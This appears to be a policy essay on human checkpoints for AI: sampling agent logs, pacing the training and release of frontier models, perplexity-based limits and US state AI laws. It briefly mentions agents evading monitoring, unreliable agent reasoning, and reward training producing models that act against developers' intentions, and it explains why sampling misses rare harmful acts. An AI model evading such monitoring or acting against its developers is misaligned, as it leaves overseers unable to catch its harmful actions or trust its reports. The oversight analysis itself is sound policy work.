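To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, people need to read a random sample of roughly 3/*p* records, where *p* is the fraction that are bad. If one record in a thousand is bad, they need to read about 3,000, whether the agents produced a hundred thousand records or a billion. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours, which a large company could easily staff every month.

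Rare disasters require much larger samples. If one record in a million is bad, a sample needs about three million records to be very likely to include a bad one. Elections avoid this problem because it usually takes many wrong ballots to change a winner, whereas one agent can do great damage in one session. Sampling can therefore measure how often agents do something common and mildly harmful, and show whether the automated check is getting worse, but it can't be relied on to find the single worst act of the year.

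Agents keep working while people read samples of their work, so sampling slows companies little and competition should put little pressure on them to drop it. But because the agents don't wait, sampling is a human-paced checkpoint only if something else has to wait for the result. For example, a company could decide that agents get no new permissions until people have read last month's sample. The records also have to be accurate. Logs of commands and file changes are safer to use than agents' written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable.

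### Deciding whether to train or release a model

Companies decide only a few times a year whether to train or release a more capable model. Each decision covers everything the model later does, and people have weeks to study the evidence. These decisions are about as rare as nuclear alarms, but they don't have to be made within ten minutes. A bad decision could also hurt the company that made it.

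Human checkpoints cause delays that hurt whoever keeps them and help their rivals. Past risks usually grew with the number of plants or laboratories, so a rule that most people obeyed removed most of the danger. AI Impacts warns that a single AI system might threaten everybody, in which case a rule could fail completely if one developer ignored it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. At the end of November, Anthropic, acting alone, moved the start of training for its next major model from November to January and reassigned more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). No particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic has delayed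 its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones.

Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), a newsletter that cites Reuters. The cost depends on how fast models follow each other. If a new generation takes *G* days to build and nothing useful happens during a wait of *W* days, the wait takes up this share of the time:

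*W*/(*G* + *W*)

If each generation of models takes 180 days to develop, a 14-day wait before using the new model takes up about 7% of the total time, and a 90-day wait takes up a third. A rival that didn't wait would finish three generations in the time a company that waited 90 days finished two. If development took 60 days, even the 14-day wait would take up 19% of the total. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because staff can keep working without the new model during the wait. But they explain why a company might accept a two-week wait on its own and ask for a law before it accepts three months.

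A fixed wait ends on a timer, like a trading halt, whether or not anyone has understood the new model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI suggests something closer to a true checkpoint. Companies would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI by some definite amount. The wait before the next stage could then last as long as that took.

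Pachocki expects important new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.70 to 0.68, where a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's models would have needed about 11 months to cross that range. At the pace Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, they need about seven weeks, so the whole crossing could fall between two meetings of a committee that meets every quarter.

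The measure itself is in dispute. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and Anthropic looks closer to any fixed limit than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) support a limit but think other proposals are better, partly because developers could cheat. They note that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, though it would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text.

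Kaplan's reply of 4 December adds that perplexity ignores everything a model learns after its first stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Such a limit could also push companies towards more training by trial and reward, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Kaplan would also track each finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

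These objections apply to relying on a single measure, and they suggest using several. Aviation regulators had a similar problem in 1965, when they replaced a simple weight limit on two-pilot aircraft with a workload test. Workload was more relevant than weight but easier to dispute, and airlines soon began to drop the third crew member. A limit on AI that depends on several disputed measurements could weaken in the same way unless someone outside the AI companies decides whether a model has passed.

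American state laws don't yet provide that. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is small for companies of that size. Illinois went furthest in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

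None of these duties requires a company to get official permission before it trains or releases a model. They let outsiders check whether companies keep their own promises, which the table suggests is a useful first step. The annual audit is the closest to a checkpoint, but a company may have released several models by the time an auditor arrives. The laws can also fail to cover the models they were meant for. California's law, as passed, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's models in 2026 took fewer.

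A federal law could bind every American developer at once. Amodei has proposed one with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. States could still pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that followed the law could still be liable for harm they carelessly caused. Mowshowitz agrees with both provisions. Liability would make developers pay for more of their mistakes, but Mowshowitz thinks it isn't enough on its own.

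Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own limits. When Amodei first called for a slower pace, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of its rivals, and a leader has less to lose from slowing down. That is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write and enforce the rule, but a weaker objection to the rule itself, since Lockheed also gained when American regulators required a flight engineer, a position it had already included in its design.

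Amodei thinks voluntary steps can spread without a law. When recruits told other companies that they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies became more interested in the practice. The 14-day wait will test this. If Anthropic still observes it in a few years, while close rivals don't and no law requires it, the wait will be a much clearer counterexample to the argument from competition than IEX's 350-microsecond delay.
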